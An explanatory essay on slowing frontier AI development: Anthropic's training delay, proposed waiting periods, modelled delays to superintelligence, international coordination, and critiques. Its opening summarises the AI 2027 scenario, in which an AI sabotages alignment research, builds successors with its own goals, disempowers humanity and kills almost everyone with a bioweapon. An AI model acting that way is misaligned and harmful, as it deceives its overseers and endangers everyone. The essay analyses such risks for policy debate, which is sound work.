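
The AI 2027 team wrote the racing ending first. According to AI 2027, they then added a branch in which OpenBrain slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

Before the two endings diverge, OpenBrain's staff notice warning signs, including apparent attempts by its AI to sabotage alignment research. The company carries on at first. Then someone resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

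By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier is 25, so each month of pause gives up about two years of human research. In 2026, when the multiplier was at most 2, a month's pause would have given up no more than two months of research. The committee therefore has to decide whether to slow down when doing so would give up a great deal of progress, and it has only suggestive evidence that the AI is dangerous.

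In the racing ending, the AI builds successors that share its own goals. Companies and governments let AI run more and more, and by 2030 people have little real power left. The AI then kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the misaligned model and switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the new approach, which turns out to work.

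Lifland agreed on AXRP that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should expect to. The team had tried for a while to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find realistic geopolitical assumptions that would give OpenBrain longer. He said all the authors would agree that OpenBrain could not be very confident of success in that ending.

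This seems a fair account of what a project can do with a short lead. A lead of a few months gives OpenBrain time for two months of extra alignment work, but it is far too short if the work takes two years. OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down without knowing how long the work will take.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had said that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

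ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training by at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted this, and that the company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to alignment and related work.

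Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese labs is rarely more than six to twelve months. Investors do not seem to have worried much about the slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though newly listed shares can rise for many other reasons.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous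 training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

A waiting period before a lab uses a new model does not have to stop it from training the next one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, the lab could use that version only for safety testing. annawang would let training continue because delaying it creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods and the next training run benefits from all of them at once.

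### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The same overhang explains why, in the AI Futures Project's modeling, Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Research continues during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than a November run could have. The main loss is that Anthropic's researchers have to wait six weeks longer for the new model's help. If that model would make research 5% to 7% faster than the current one does, six weeks without it cost two to three days of progress. (These percentages are only an illustration, and do not come from the AI Futures Project.)

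Amodei and Lifland are therefore measuring different things. The delay might push Anthropic's next release back by most of six weeks, which matters a lot to a company whose rivals are close behind. But it hardly slows the research that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Moving 100 people to safety work might slow that research more.

A waiting period has a larger effect, because it applies to each successive model. Lifland estimated the effect of companies keeping to such a rule throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

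| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

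The delay can be longer than the wait because researchers are always using AI that is one waiting period out of date, and this holds them back throughout takeoff. If AI's multiplier does not change much within a single wait, the total is roughly

delay ≈ wait × ln(multiplier at the end ÷ multiplier at the start)

If the multiplier rises tenfold, the logarithm is about 2.3, so a 14-day wait causes a delay of 32 days and a 60-day wait causes a delay of 138 days. These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's results. As they point out, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

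In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that his proposed wait would delay those capabilities by much less than that. By the rough formula, a one-year delay would require a wait of about five months.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

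Lifland is more positive about waiting periods, but wants them longer. He would also rather limit how much compute companies can use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. A limit on research compute would slow the research itself, which Anthropic's delay mostly doesn't affect.

### Slowing down alone or together

A leader that pauses alone can delay a dangerous capability only by the length of its lead over the nearest rival that keeps going. In the AI Futures Project scenario where OpenBrain has two rivals one month behind it, a six-week pause would delay that capability by about a month and leave OpenBrain two weeks behind. If progress were ten times as fast as usual, OpenBrain would start with 6.8 times its rivals' effective compute, and after the pause they would have 2.6 times as much as OpenBrain. Close rivals therefore make it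 harder for a company to be cautious and stay ahead.

Rivals could make slowing down easier for the leader by copying its caution. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's safety practices because good candidates prefer to work for responsible employers. He says a leading company has more influence over others' practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing for the lead makes others race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

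Many people at the labs want a joint solution. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated research could improve AI faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

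*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter whose signatories at launch included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They ask for the means to carry out a pause, which do not yet exist, rather than for an immediate pause. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

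Three other lab heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, supported Amodei's September proposal, and later that month the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after the proposal there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

A legal waiting period for all American labs would barely change their positions relative to one another, but it could use up much of the United States' lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 60-day wait would delay American superintelligence by about four months, which is a third of a twelve-month lead or two thirds of a six-month one. The loss would be somewhat smaller than that, because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones. President Trump has warned that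 tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can also slow China down, for example by tightening chip controls.

Lifland doubts that any US lead is long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government negotiates, partly to show China that they are serious. If China insisted on racing, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

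In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the two countries verify that neither is starting an intelligence explosion, and use the ten-year delay to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox point out that even with the delay, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

### Who should set the pace

A wide lead gives a cautious company more time for safety, but also more power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and argues that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power. Even if Anthropic is sincerely concerned, it could stop being cautious at any time, and a company far ahead would have no rival strong enough to hold it back.

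Slowing down together avoids some of this conflict, because several projects can have time for safety without any of them being far ahead. The AI Futures Project's plan would slow research and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is difficult to get them all to agree and to make sure that nobody cheats.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argues that large labs can easily absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules, especially if they sell a single family of models. The rules would be much harder on businesses that make many small, specialised models.

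This is a reasonable objection to compulsory testing and audits if the law covers small developers. It applies less well to the waiting period, which is meant for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so most small models would be exempt. If the law compared each new model with the best one already in use anywhere, followers could immediately use a model that only matched the leader's, and the wait would mainly delay the leader.
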